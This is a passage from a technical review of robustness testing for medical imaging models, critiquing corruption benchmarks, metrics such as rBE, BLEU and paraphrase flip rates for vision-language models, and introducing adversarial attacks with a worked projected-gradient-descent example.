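Accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of performance on altered ones. AlexNet and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were within 0.2 points of each other on clean images but 9.1 points apart on altered ones. ViT-B/16 had its largest advantage over AlexNet on noise, where its BE was 50.

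VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, but its rBE of 114 indicates that it degraded more, and Di Salvo and colleagues call its drop severe. The two measures probably disagree because rBE averages ratios, with AlexNet's loss on each fault as the denominator. When a fault barely affects AlexNet, the denominator is tiny, so a modest loss by VGG16 on that fault can outweigh its better results on others.

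Di Salvo and colleagues also write that task-specific faults, such as bubbles and black corners, had the least impact on three of the networks. This does not follow from the BE scores, because DenseNet121's score of 78 on these faults means only that it made 78% as many errors as AlexNet, and both may have done badly.

### A negative score that the formula does not allow for

In *BioFuse*, Hossain and Harris-Birtill (2026) ran the same benchmark on a system built from nine biomedical foundation models. For each dataset, the system picks a combination of these models, joins their numerical outputs, and trains XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on clean images. The results below are ordered from lowest to highest rBE, on the scale where AlexNet is 1.

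| Dataset | rBE | BE | Clean balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | −6.210 | 2.085 | 0.093 |
| PathMNIST | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.035 |
| OCTMNIST | 1.715 | 1.256 | 0.202 |
| OrganSMNIST | 2.065 | 1.256 | 0.272 |
| RetinaMNIST | 2.426 | 1.067 | 0.505 |
| BloodMNIST | 2.654 | 2.103 | 0.012 |
| ChestMNIST | 2.930 | 1.424 | 0.461 |
| OrganAMNIST | 2.992 | 2.225 | 0.092 |
| DermaMNIST | 3.020 | 1.296 | 0.376 |
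| TissueMNIST | 3.082 | 1.481 | 0.421 |
| BreastMNIST | 3.243 | 1.591 | 0.204 |
| OrganCMNIST | 6.289 | 3.352 | 0.141 |
| Mean | 2.070 | 1.640 | – |

The mean rBE of 2.07 includes −6.21 for PneumoniaMNIST, a set of children's chest X-rays. The mean for the other eleven datasets is 2.83.

The ratio is negative only when one model's error rises and the other's falls, so under at least one fault, one of the two models must have made fewer errors on the altered X-rays than on the clean ones. The explanation in a footnote, that BioFuse's error increased less than AlexNet's, is wrong because two increases give a positive ratio. For example, if BioFuse's error rises by 0.02 and AlexNet's by 0.10, the ratio is 0.2.

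Hossain and Harris-Birtill add that certain faults make lung infiltrates (the cloudy areas that pneumonia causes) easier to see. If that helped BioFuse while AlexNet got worse, the ratio would be negative, but its size is harder to explain this way. If the dataset's ratios average −6.21, at least one of them is −6.21 or lower. BioFuse's clean error was 0.093 and could not fall by more than that, so AlexNet's error under the same fault could have risen by at most 0.093 / 6.21 = 0.015. BioFuse also cannot have improved under every fault unless AlexNet was remarkably good. The BE of 2.085 means that BioFuse's errors averaged about twice AlexNet's, so if BioFuse's error had stayed at or below 0.093 under every fault, AlexNet's would have been 0.045 or less under at least one.

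AlexNet may also have improved slightly while BioFuse got worse. In a hypothetical example, BioFuse's error rate rises by 0.16 under one of the thirteen faults and AlexNet's falls by 0.0014, which makes the ratio −114. If the other twelve ratios average 2.8, the dataset's rBE is (−114 + 33.6) / 13 ≈ −6.2. A fall of 0.0014 corresponds to about three more correct answers among 1,170 readings of normal X-rays (234 images at five strengths). If AlexNet had instead got three more wrong, the ratio would be +114 and the dataset's rBE about +11.4.

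Chuah and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on a 28 × 28 version of the same X-rays and found that changing the contrast of the test images barely changed the error. AlexNet may behave similarly, so this is some indirect support for a near-zero denominator. The toolkit includes AlexNet's reference errors, according to its PyPI page, so this is easy to check.

Dropping the −6.21 does not fully solve the problem, since a small denominator can also inflate a positive score, as may have happened with OrganCMNIST's 6.289. The median of all twelve values, 2.79, is less sensitive to extreme scores of either sign. Reporting the loss in percentage points for each fault would be better still. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which averaged over faults on seven MedMNIST datasets, acknowledges that such averages do not isolate the source of a difference between models.

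The broader result is probably right, since BioFuse has a mean BE of 1.64, more than twice ViT-B/16's 0.763, and scores below 1 only on PathMNIST. Hossain and Harris-Birtill suspect that a fault affects the component models differently, so their joined outputs conflict. But they tested only the combined system on the altered images, so the weakness could equally lie in the individual models or in XGBoost.

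(They also describe the benchmark as having eleven faults for every dataset. In the list by Di Salvo and colleagues, only the tissue slides and blood cells have eleven.)

### Newer tests, and faults simulated at the source

How a developer adapts a pretrained model can affect robustness more than the choice of model. *MoPET* (2026) gave each MedMNIST-C test image one randomly chosen fault, or none, at a random strength, and used the same faults and strengths for every method. DINOv3, a large general-purpose image model, lost 4.52 points of accuracy when all its parameters were retrained, but 29.91 points when adapted with AdaptFormer, which trains only small added modules. LoRA, another method that trains few parameters, was among the most robust overall. In *MedFM-Robust*, however, which tested other models and tasks, LoRA degraded nearly twice as much as full retraining. A robustness result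 for a foundation model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a product that adapts the model differently.

MedMNIST-C alters the finished picture. In a real scanner many faults arise earlier, in the measurements, and the reconstruction software then spreads them across the image. In CT, for instance, a detector element with slightly wrong sensitivity leaves a ring. *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) simulates this on OrganAMNIST, the set of abdominal CT slices:

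1. Compute the measurements S that a scanner would have recorded for the original image O.
2. Change the sensitivity of each simulated detector by up to 10%, which gives distorted measurements S'.
3. Reconstruct an image R from S and an image R' from S'.
4. Add the difference to the original: O' = O + (R' − R).

Using O + (R' − R) instead of R' removes most of the error that the simulated reconstruction introduces. With R' alone, a network might fail because of that error rather than the ring. MedMNIST-C has no ring fault and applies the same thirteen faults to CT images as to chest X-rays.

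*Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) separates two physical sources of X-ray noise, the limited number of photons (quantum noise) and the detector's electronics. Its noise levels range from realistic low-dose imaging to the upper end of what clinics observe, so they correspond to clinical conditions in a way that MedMNIST-C's do not. Classification was considerably more robust than segmentation. Some diagnostic tasks failed badly under quantum noise and others were more sensitive to electronic noise, a difference that a single noise score would have hidden.

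Chuah and colleagues describe ROOD-MRI as a benchmark for measuring how sensitive a segmentation model is to corrupted and unfamiliar MRI scans. *MID* (2026) applied its faults to prostate scans: ghosting (faint copies of the anatomy), Rician noise (random noise as it appears in MRI) and patient motion, each at three strengths. The network takes two kinds of MRI image as input, but the test altered only one. A patient who moves during the examination may spoil both, so this design can make a network look more robust than it is.

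*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) ran the segmentation program TumorSynth on clean and altered versions of the same brain scans. Ghosting changed the output most, with a Dice score between the two outputs of 0.79 at the mildest of five strengths and 0.69 at the strongest. Rician noise had the next largest effect, followed by spikes in the raw measurements. Blur, uneven brightness and gamma changes had smaller effects. These scores measure agreement with the program's own output on the clean scans, not whether the segmentations were correct.

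### Comparing a classifier with radiologists

A drop in accuracy is hard to judge without knowing whether a doctor could still read the image. In *DreamOn*, Lerch, Huber and colleagues (2024) asked four radiologists to sort breast ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant, and compared them with ResNet-18 networks trained on 600 images. The noise in the images doubled at each of six levels. At the highest level, most networks did no better than chance (33% balanced accuracy).

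The networks did better than the radiologists on clean images but worse at the three highest levels of Gaussian noise. At those levels, the radiologists' median balanced accuracy was 66.7%, 61.7% and 58.4%, against 44.2%, 41.3% and 34.7% for a network trained without added images. Lerch and colleagues also tried DreamOn, in which a generative network produces extra training images that blend two classes, such as 20% benign and 80% malignant. This raised the network's accuracy to 55.1%, 44.7% and 45.3%, but lowered it somewhat on clean and mildly noisy images.

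The gap at high noise is large, and even the weakest radiologist beat every network there. Finer differences are unreliable because each radiologist saw only 30 images per level, which gives an accuracy of 60% a standard error of about 9 points. Their accuracy even rose between levels 1 and 3, although more noise is unlikely to have helped them. The comparison also dates from 2024 and uses one small network, so it is weak evidence about current models. The design is still worth copying because it gives testers a reason to stop adding noise once radiologists can no longer read the image, since a network should then output a request for a new one.

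### Training on the faults in the test

If a network does badly on a corruption benchmark, the obvious remedy is to add the same faults to its training images. Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much this improves performance and, more usefully, how much of the improvement remains when the test images contain other faults.

ResNet-18 trained without any added faults had an average AUROC of 84.1 (out of 100) on the altered test sets. Training on all of MedMNIST-C's faults raised it by 9.2 points. The gain fell to 4.0 points when the faults were divided into five categories (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific) and the network was always tested on a category it had not trained on. More than half of the original gain had therefore come from training on the same categories of fault that appeared in the test. For the kidney cells, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 0.9.

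RandAugment, a standard method that applies generic image changes without medical knowledge, gained 3.9 points. It did better than the held-out version of the medical faults on six datasets, worse on five and the same on one. Di Salvo and colleagues present their results as evidence for building medical knowledge into training. The results support this for faults the developer has foreseen, but training on medical faults had no clear advantage over generic changes for unforeseen ones.

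Chuah and colleagues trained and tested networks on the same five faults. In one test, they applied each fault to each image with a probability of one half, so an image could have up to five at once. On these chest X-rays, networks trained on images with at most one fault each had an error rate 9.9 percentage points lower than networks trained on clean images. On breast ultrasound, the difference was 5.2 points. Training on single faults therefore also helped with combinations of them. It may not help with unfamiliar faults, however, since networks trained on adversarial noise did about as badly on rotated, tilted and blurred X-rays as networks trained on clean images.

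Developers can reasonably train on simulated faults, and those who expect blur should include it. But the benchmark then measures performance on faults the network has already seen, and comparing it with a network that never saw them is unfair. To keep the test informative, developers can withhold whole categories of fault from training, as Di Salvo and colleagues did. Withholding only some strengths or random draws would make the test much weaker.

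### Do simulated faults predict real ones?

Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024), in *RoMIA*, trained on simulated faults and tested on real ones. They started with six networks trained to detect five findings on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. The test images were smartphone photographs of X-rays from CheXphoto, like those doctors in some places send to a colleague. They left out CheXphoto's simulated versions because these resembled the training faults. The AUROC of the original networks was 10–14% lower on the real photographs.

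RoMIA replaces a quarter of the training images with versions that have simulated glare, tilt or moiré (the stripes that appear in photographs of screens). It then trains the network briefly on 500 X-rays from the NIH mixed with images from Stanford, and it removes fine detail from every image before classification. Together the three steps raised AUROC by 3–5% and cut misclassifications by 22.6% on average. Each step helped on its own, so training on simulated faults does help with real photographs. However, most of the performance loss remained, and the gain may be somewhat overstated, because Anand and colleagues kept the three simulated faults that worked best and acknowledge that this choice may reflect their use of CheXphoto for testing.

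Whether a simulated test ranks models correctly is a separate matter, and the most direct study of it concerns street scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation models on fifteen simulated faults at medium strength and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the correlation between average simulated and real performance was 0.759. For single conditions it varied widely:

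| Simulated fault | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy, which is reasonable for choosing among models. But a correlation does not show how much performance is lost, and a hospital with one known problem, such as an ageing detector, depends on the single row for that problem in a table like this one. None of the studies discussed here provides a comparable table for medical faults.

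A simulated fault can also be much harsher than the real one. In *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, a study of plant disease, a network trained on ordinary photographs had balanced accuracies of 0.607, 0.472 and 0.513 under simulated overexposure, but 0.967, 0.952 and 0.977 on real over-lit photographs. The over-lit photographs came from the same collection, so the network had probably trained on similar ones, which weakens the comparison. The study nonetheless withdrew its earlier claim that the simulated results were evidence of robustness.

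Some medical researchers check their simulations against real images. *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses* (2024) measured the contrast between white and grey matter, which averaged 0.124 in scans with simulated moderate contrast loss and 0.131 in routine hospital scans. It had no reliable measure for comparing motion, so it took its motion settings from earlier studies. *Adaptive MDA-Net* compared simulated and real poor-quality retinal photographs on brightness, contrast, sharpness, colour balance and darkening towards the edge. The simulated images covered the range of the real ones on all five, but no ophthalmologist judged whether they looked real. Such checks can expose a bad simulation, but simulated images can match real ones on every measured property and still differ in another that affects the network.

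Simulated motion seems to be an imperfect substitute for real motion in MRI. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI* (2026) trained two networks to remove motion artifacts, one on simulated motion and the other on real motion. At the two hospitals with motion-free reference scans, the network trained on real motion produced images closer to the reference. The study attributes this to complex patterns in real motion that simulations do not reproduce.

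Real faults also tend to occur together, while MedMNIST-C applies one at a time. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* describes a doctor photographing wrist X-rays from a screen in an urgent case, which adds resizing, compression and display artifacts to any faults in the original.

A tester with enough budget can record the same object twice, which tests the classifier on a real fault instead of a simulated one. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used tissue samples imaged on several scanners and found that the foundation models' outputs depended on the scanner. Because the tissue was identical, differences in patients or disease frequency cannot explain this. Glass slides and printed X-rays suit this approach because a second scan or photograph harms nobody. A second CT scan exposes the patient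 to more radiation, which is one reason simulation remains the usual method for CT.

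## Testing medical models that combine images and text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written prompt and returns text. The same model can answer a question about an X-ray, write a caption for it, or give the coordinates of a box around a lesion.

Local robustness, as defined earlier, compares the top-scoring class before and after a change, but a vision-language model (VLM) has no fixed list of classes. It writes its answer one token at a time, with a new set of scores for each token, so there is no single margin. Two differently worded answers can also mean the same thing. The tester must therefore choose a rule for when an answer counts as correct, and the measured robustness depends on that rule. In addition, VLMs are far too large for current verifiers.

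The prompt is part of the input too, so a perturbation set can contain rewordings of the question as well as altered images. Rewordings can't be bounded by a radius, so someone has to judge whether "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" mean the same thing.

### Altered images in four tasks

*MedFM-Robust* applies 40 simulated faults to medical images. Twelve suit any kind of image: three types of noise, two of blur, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation, rotation, scaling and shifting. The other 28 imitate problems of particular imaging methods, such as metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and light reflections in endoscopy. The SSIM-based severity levels mentioned earlier range from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level 5, though some faults never reach level 5.

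Three of the tasks test vision-language models. Visual question answering is scored by the share of correct answers, and captioning mainly by BLEU, a measure of shared wording. In grounding, the model must locate something, and its box counts as correct if the intersection over union (IoU) with the reference box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a lesion's box is 90 pixels wide and the model's box is the same size but shifted 30 pixels to one side, the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5 and the answer is correct, but a shift of 31 pixels lowers the IoU to 59/121 ≈ 0.49 and makes the answer wrong.

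The five VLMs were Google's medical models MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5, the medical model LLaVA-Med, and two general models, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini.

| Task | Model | Unaltered images | Altered images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gemini-2.5-flash | 67.0% | 30.9% | 36.1 points |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | About 44% | About 6 points |
| Questions | MedGemma | – | – | 3.1 points |
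| Grounding | MedGemma | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 points |
| Grounding | MedGemma-1.5 | 69.2% | 29.0% | 40.2 points |
| Grounding | General models | 0–10% | – | – |
| Captions | MedGemma | – | – | 0.013 BLEU |
| Captions | All five | – | – | Under 0.025 BLEU |

Gemini-2.5-flash answered the most questions correctly on clean images but lost 36.1 points, more than half of its accuracy, on degraded ones. This doesn't fit well with the benchmark's breakdown by fault, in which the most damaging faults, motion blur and Gaussian blur, lowered accuracy by only about 8 points each. The losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma would average 9 points over five models even if the other two had lost nothing. The two results probably cover different models or severities, so Gemini's loss may not show the effect of a typical fault.

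*MedFM-Robust* attributes the collapse in grounding to fine-tuning, because the medical models had LoRA training for that task and none for the others. But the tasks also differed, so the training may not be the cause. The general models, which had no such training, found so few boxes on clean images that their scores could barely fall. The IoU cut-off of 0.5 may also exaggerate the damage, since a slight shift in a box can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The average IoU would show whether the boxes moved a little or a long way. Rotation and shifting also move the lesion, so the reference box has to move with it. An error in this step cannot be the main explanation, however, because JPEG compression (32.9 points) and Gaussian noise (32.6 points) did the most harm and neither moves the lesion.

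The fourth task is segmentation, tested with MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. The gap between LoRA and full retraining noted earlier comes from this task, where mean IoU fell by 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full retraining. The drop was largest for endoscopy images (0.050) and smallest for brain MRI (0.019). Nine of the fifteen most damaging faults were specific to medical imaging, but so are 28 of the benchmark's 40 faults. The count therefore does not support the interpretation in *MedFM-Robust* that such faults are especially harmful.

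### Why caption scores barely moved

BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a generated text also occur in a reference text. In the version that uses single words and word pairs,

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the caption's words and word pairs that appear in the reference. BP is a penalty for short captions, exp(1 − r/c) when the caption has c words and the reference has a larger number r.

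If the reference is "There is no evidence of pneumothorax", the false caption "There is evidence of pneumothorax" has p₁ = 5/5, p₂ = 3/4 and BP = exp(1 − 6/5) ≈ 0.82, so it scores 0.71. The true caption "No collapsed lung is seen" scores 0 because it shares two words but no word pairs with the reference.

BLEU and similar metrics score how closely a generated report's wording matches a reference report, so they can miss small changes in wording that alter the clinical meaning. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li et al., 2025) collects such cases, including a 3-cm mass that becomes an 8-cm mass. *RadSight* (2026) therefore avoids BLEU and compares findings instead. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar et al., 2026) tested metrics on CT reports. When a language model rephrased reports without changing the findings, BLEU and three similar metrics fell by 1% to 49%. Clinicians then rated 175 reports on which the metrics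 disagreed. The correlation with their ratings was 0.26–0.35 for those four metrics and 0.70 for GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinical errors.

BLEU is thus sensitive to wording but not to meaning. If noise hides a lesion and the model writes its usual kind of caption without mentioning it, the BLEU score hardly changes. This may have happened with Gemini-2.5-flash, which lost over half its accuracy on questions about altered images while its captions supposedly stayed as good. There are other possible explanations, since the two tasks used different images and many captions may need only the scan type and body part, which are still recognisable under heavy noise. Even so, the small loss in BLEU is poor evidence that the captions remained correct.

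One simple check would be to score captions written for a blank image or for another patient's scan. If BLEU stayed near its normal value, it could not detect the loss of the whole image, let alone the effect of some noise. *MedFM-Robust* has no such baseline. Scoring each finding separately would also help. *RadMatch* (2026) extracts the findings from both reports and matches them, so each counted error can be traced to a particular pair. No such score can be exact, because experts themselves disagree. Li and colleagues compared six radiologists' counts of significant errors and found average correlations between 0.12 and 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports.

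### The same question in other words

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible X-ray, 92,856 in all. For a model M and a question q with paraphrases P(q),

flip(M, q) = 1 if M(p) ≠ M(q) for at least one p in P(q), and 0 otherwise.

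This is local robustness with a small, finite set of perturbations, so a tester can check all of them. In the main results, each paraphrase is instead counted separately, and flip rates on the Boston images ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, another medical model. Changes of framing, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", caused many more flips (25–35%) than synonyms did (6–8%).

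A model can be consistent because it ignores the image, as a classifier that always outputs "no finding" does. The version with a 3.3% flip rate was 40.0% accurate on the Spanish images, below the 50% expected from guessing. To test whether the model used the image, Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced the X-ray with a blank image or with another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Flips when reworded | Same answer with a blank image | New answer with another patient's X-ray |
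|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent model and relied least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish one, and CheXagent does not fit the pattern. The consistency ranking also depends on which questions are used and how flips are counted. In the main results, MedGemma-27B flipped its answers more often than MedGemma-4B (10.6% versus 6.7%).

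*MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On six benchmarks, three of them medical, models reached more than half of their usual accuracy without any images. Image faults can do little damage on questions that a model can answer without the image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a study of everyday images, corrects for this by dividing the loss of accuracy by the accuracy that the image adds. Suppose noise lowers one model's accuracy by 3 points and another's by 6. If the image raises the first model's accuracy from 45% to 50%, noise removes 3/5 = 60% of the image's benefit. If the image raises the second model's accuracy from 30% to 67%, noise removes 6/37 ≈ 16%.

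A model's stated confidence cannot replace these checks. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-4B, Lingshu-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B to grade mammograms and rate their confidence in each option. Confidence did not fall when they altered the image, or even when they replaced it with a blank image or an unrelated photograph. Shuffling the options changed most models' answers, but that test also added filler options such as "Not Assessable", so the order may not be the only cause. On the standard 0-to-6 assessment scale, no model did better than always choosing the most common category, so the models had little skill for the changes to reduce.

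### Brain scans in a different order

In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (August 2026) reported tests on MRI scans of 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. Tissue examination had confirmed every diagnosis. Each model received a patient's slices in order and had to answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure".

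The researchers then reversed or shuffled the slices, moved those showing the lesion to the start or end, reworded the prompt, or swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt. They counted any change of answer as a flip. In a separate test, they removed every slice that showed the lesion. The table gives percentages for contrast-enhanced T1 scans, then for T2 scans.

| Model and version | Accuracy | Flips, slices reversed | Flips, diagnoses swapped | Flips, prompt reworded | Diagnosis given without lesion slices |
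|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 72.2 / 52.2 | 5.6 / 14.4 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 5.6 / 8.9 | 26.7 / 10.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (June 2025) | 80.0 / 63.3 | 11.1 / 21.1 | 6.7 / 11.1 | 3.3 / 11.1 | 58.9 / 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 / 45.6 | 7.8 / 16.7 | 14.4 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 5.6 | 31.1 / 1.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6 / 47.8 | 23.9 / 48.9 | 59.1 / 67.8 | 19.3 / 27.8 | 76.1 / 27.8 |

MedGemma-27B, the only medical model of the four, was by far the least stable. Naming metastasis before glioblastoma changed its answer for most patients. The low rates are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 5.6% runs from 1.1% to 11.1%. Repeating an unchanged query can also change the answer, and the study doesn't report how often it does.

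When GPT-5.4 changed its answer on T2 scans after the slices were altered, the new answer was correct 83% of the time, partly because many of its original answers were wrong. Among patients it had diagnosed correctly, no single alteration made more than 9.2% of the diagnoses wrong, compared with up to 55.8% for MedGemma-27B. But reversing the order of the slices made GPT-5.4 switch the side of the brain where it reported the lesion in 20.5% of T2 cases, although no image had been mirrored.

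When the lesion slices are removed from a scan, the right answer is "unsure", which a neuroradiologist chose for all 30 such scans in a blinded check. Explicitly instructing GPT-5.4 to answer "unsure" when the evidence is insufficient lowered its rate of unfounded diagnoses on T1 scans from 26.7% to 20.0%.

On a different task, grading tumours in 100 patients from the public BraTS collection, GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 3–14% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 6–26%. GPT-5.4 is the newest closed model with results in this section. A hospital using a later version would have to repeat the tests.

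### Irrelevant text and image quality

Clinics could also use a VLM to reject poor images, in which case its answer *should* change when the image gets worse. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, July 2026) tested 16 open models from the MedGemma, Lingshu, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA and InternVL 3.5 families. The models rated images from 1 to 5, and the images had seven kinds of fault at five strengths.

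Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, while altered brightness lowered it by only 0.8%. Some ratings rose when they should have fallen. For example, InternVL-14B rated mammograms 31.4% higher after the researchers added impulse noise, perhaps because bright specks resemble calcifications. Three models' ratings barely responded to faults and showed almost no correlation with the other models' ratings, so their stability probably reflected a lack of sensitivity.

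The next test added one sentence to the prompt and left the image unchanged. A claim that the image came from a world-class institution raised ratings by 17.2% on average, and a claim that it came from an old device lowered them by 14.7%. Ratings from MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B both fell by about 38% with the old-device claim.

The most extreme result was a 95.6% rise for InternVL-8B on one set of mammograms. This figure averages the results for all the added sentences, including the unflattering ones about old devices and medical students, so the model may have reacted more to the presence of an extra sentence than to its content. Adding a neutral sentence, such as "this was taken on a Tuesday", would have tested that. The original average must also have been below 2.6, since the scale ends at 5, and this low starting value makes the percentage rise look larger.

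### Rare anatomy

A model that relies on what is typical will do worst on atypical patients. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys and a heart on the right side, and 100 images of typical anatomy. It asks the same simple questions about both, such as how many kidneys are visible. The images are unaltered, so this tests distribution shift, not perturbations. The last column shows how often models gave the answer that fits typical anatomy when the image was unusual.

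| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | "Typical" answer to unusual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Mean of 25 models | 71% | 28% | – |

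When GPT-5 got images of unusual anatomy wrong, it gave the answer for typical anatomy about seven times in eight. For fused kidneys, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on typical anatomy and one of the lowest on unusual anatomy, so some of its correct answers may have been right only because it defaulted to the typical answer.

Increasing model size barely improved results on unusual anatomy. In the Qwen3-VL family, the score rose from 25.0% with 2 billion parameters to 25.9% with 235 billion. Adding a warning to the prompt that the image might show a rare case raised most models' scores by 4 to 14 points but lowered GLM-4.5V's by 6. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

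Mayer and colleagues also wrote a few questions about treatment decisions, on which three models did better for unusual anatomy than for typical anatomy. This was because the models tended to pick the more cautious option, which happened to be right for the unusual cases, not because they had become better at recognising unusual anatomy.

### Would a clinician write this?

The earlier objection that adversarial images do not occur in clinics also applies to some text changes. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed robustness studies of medical language models, using a search up to September 2025, and assessed whether a practising clinician could plausibly have written the altered prompts in routine work. Of the 33 studies, 11 met this standard, three partly met it and 19 did not.

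Fifteen of the 19 relied on deliberate deception, such as instructions hidden in an image or a request to explain why a wrong answer is right. All three radiology studies were in this group. Three others used text that no clinic produces, such as notes with the key terms masked out, and one swapped the patient's gender. (That exclusion is debatable, since a hospital has good reason to ask whether advice changes with gender when it shouldn't.)

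Chang and colleagues did not pool the outcomes, so the review cannot show whether models fail less often under realistic changes. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient for deployment decisions and recommend realistic tests in addition to adversarial ones.

Rewording a question is clearly realistic by their standard. Swapping two diagnoses in a prompt is less realistic, because a hospital's software would normally fix the order once. MedGemma-27B's flips still matter, because a developer's arbitrary choice of order would decide many diagnoses.

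Leading questions may be the most realistic change, because doctors who request a scan often say what they suspect. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) uses them to test GPT-5.4 and a specialised model, Neuro-VL, on 320 brain scans reported as normal. The test compares neutral requests with ones like "Locate and describe the abscess on the left", and also adds symptoms or earlier findings that suggest a disease. Scoring is fairly simple, because an abscess described in a normal scan is almost certainly invented. Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that such hints can strongly affect answers. When they wrongly told models to expect unusual anatomy, the models failed on the typical images instead.

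## Searching for the worst input with adversarial attacks

A corruption benchmark checks a few altered copies of each image, chosen in advance. An adversarial attack instead searches the whole perturbation set for a copy that the network gets wrong. Testers can estimate robust accuracy by attacking every test image and measuring the share that the network still classifies correctly.

Random trials rarely find such a copy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

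### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the network becomes less sure of the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to y. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

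xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))).

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Move any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop if the prediction becomes wrong.
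6. Restart from other random points. One success in any run breaks the image.

Suppose an image has two pixels with grey levels 120 and 80, the radius is 2 levels and the step is 1 level. The network has two classes, and the correct one leads by

m = 0.8 − 0.12(x₁ − 120) + 0.3(x₂ − 80).

With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A random start at (121.5, 79.2) gives m = 0.38 and a loss of 0.52. The gradient is (0.049, −0.122), so the attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second to reach (122.5, 78.2). The first pixel may not exceed 122, so the projection moves the point to (122, 78.2), where m = 0.02 and the loss is 0.68. A second step and projection end at (122, 78), where m = −0.04 and the network is wrong.

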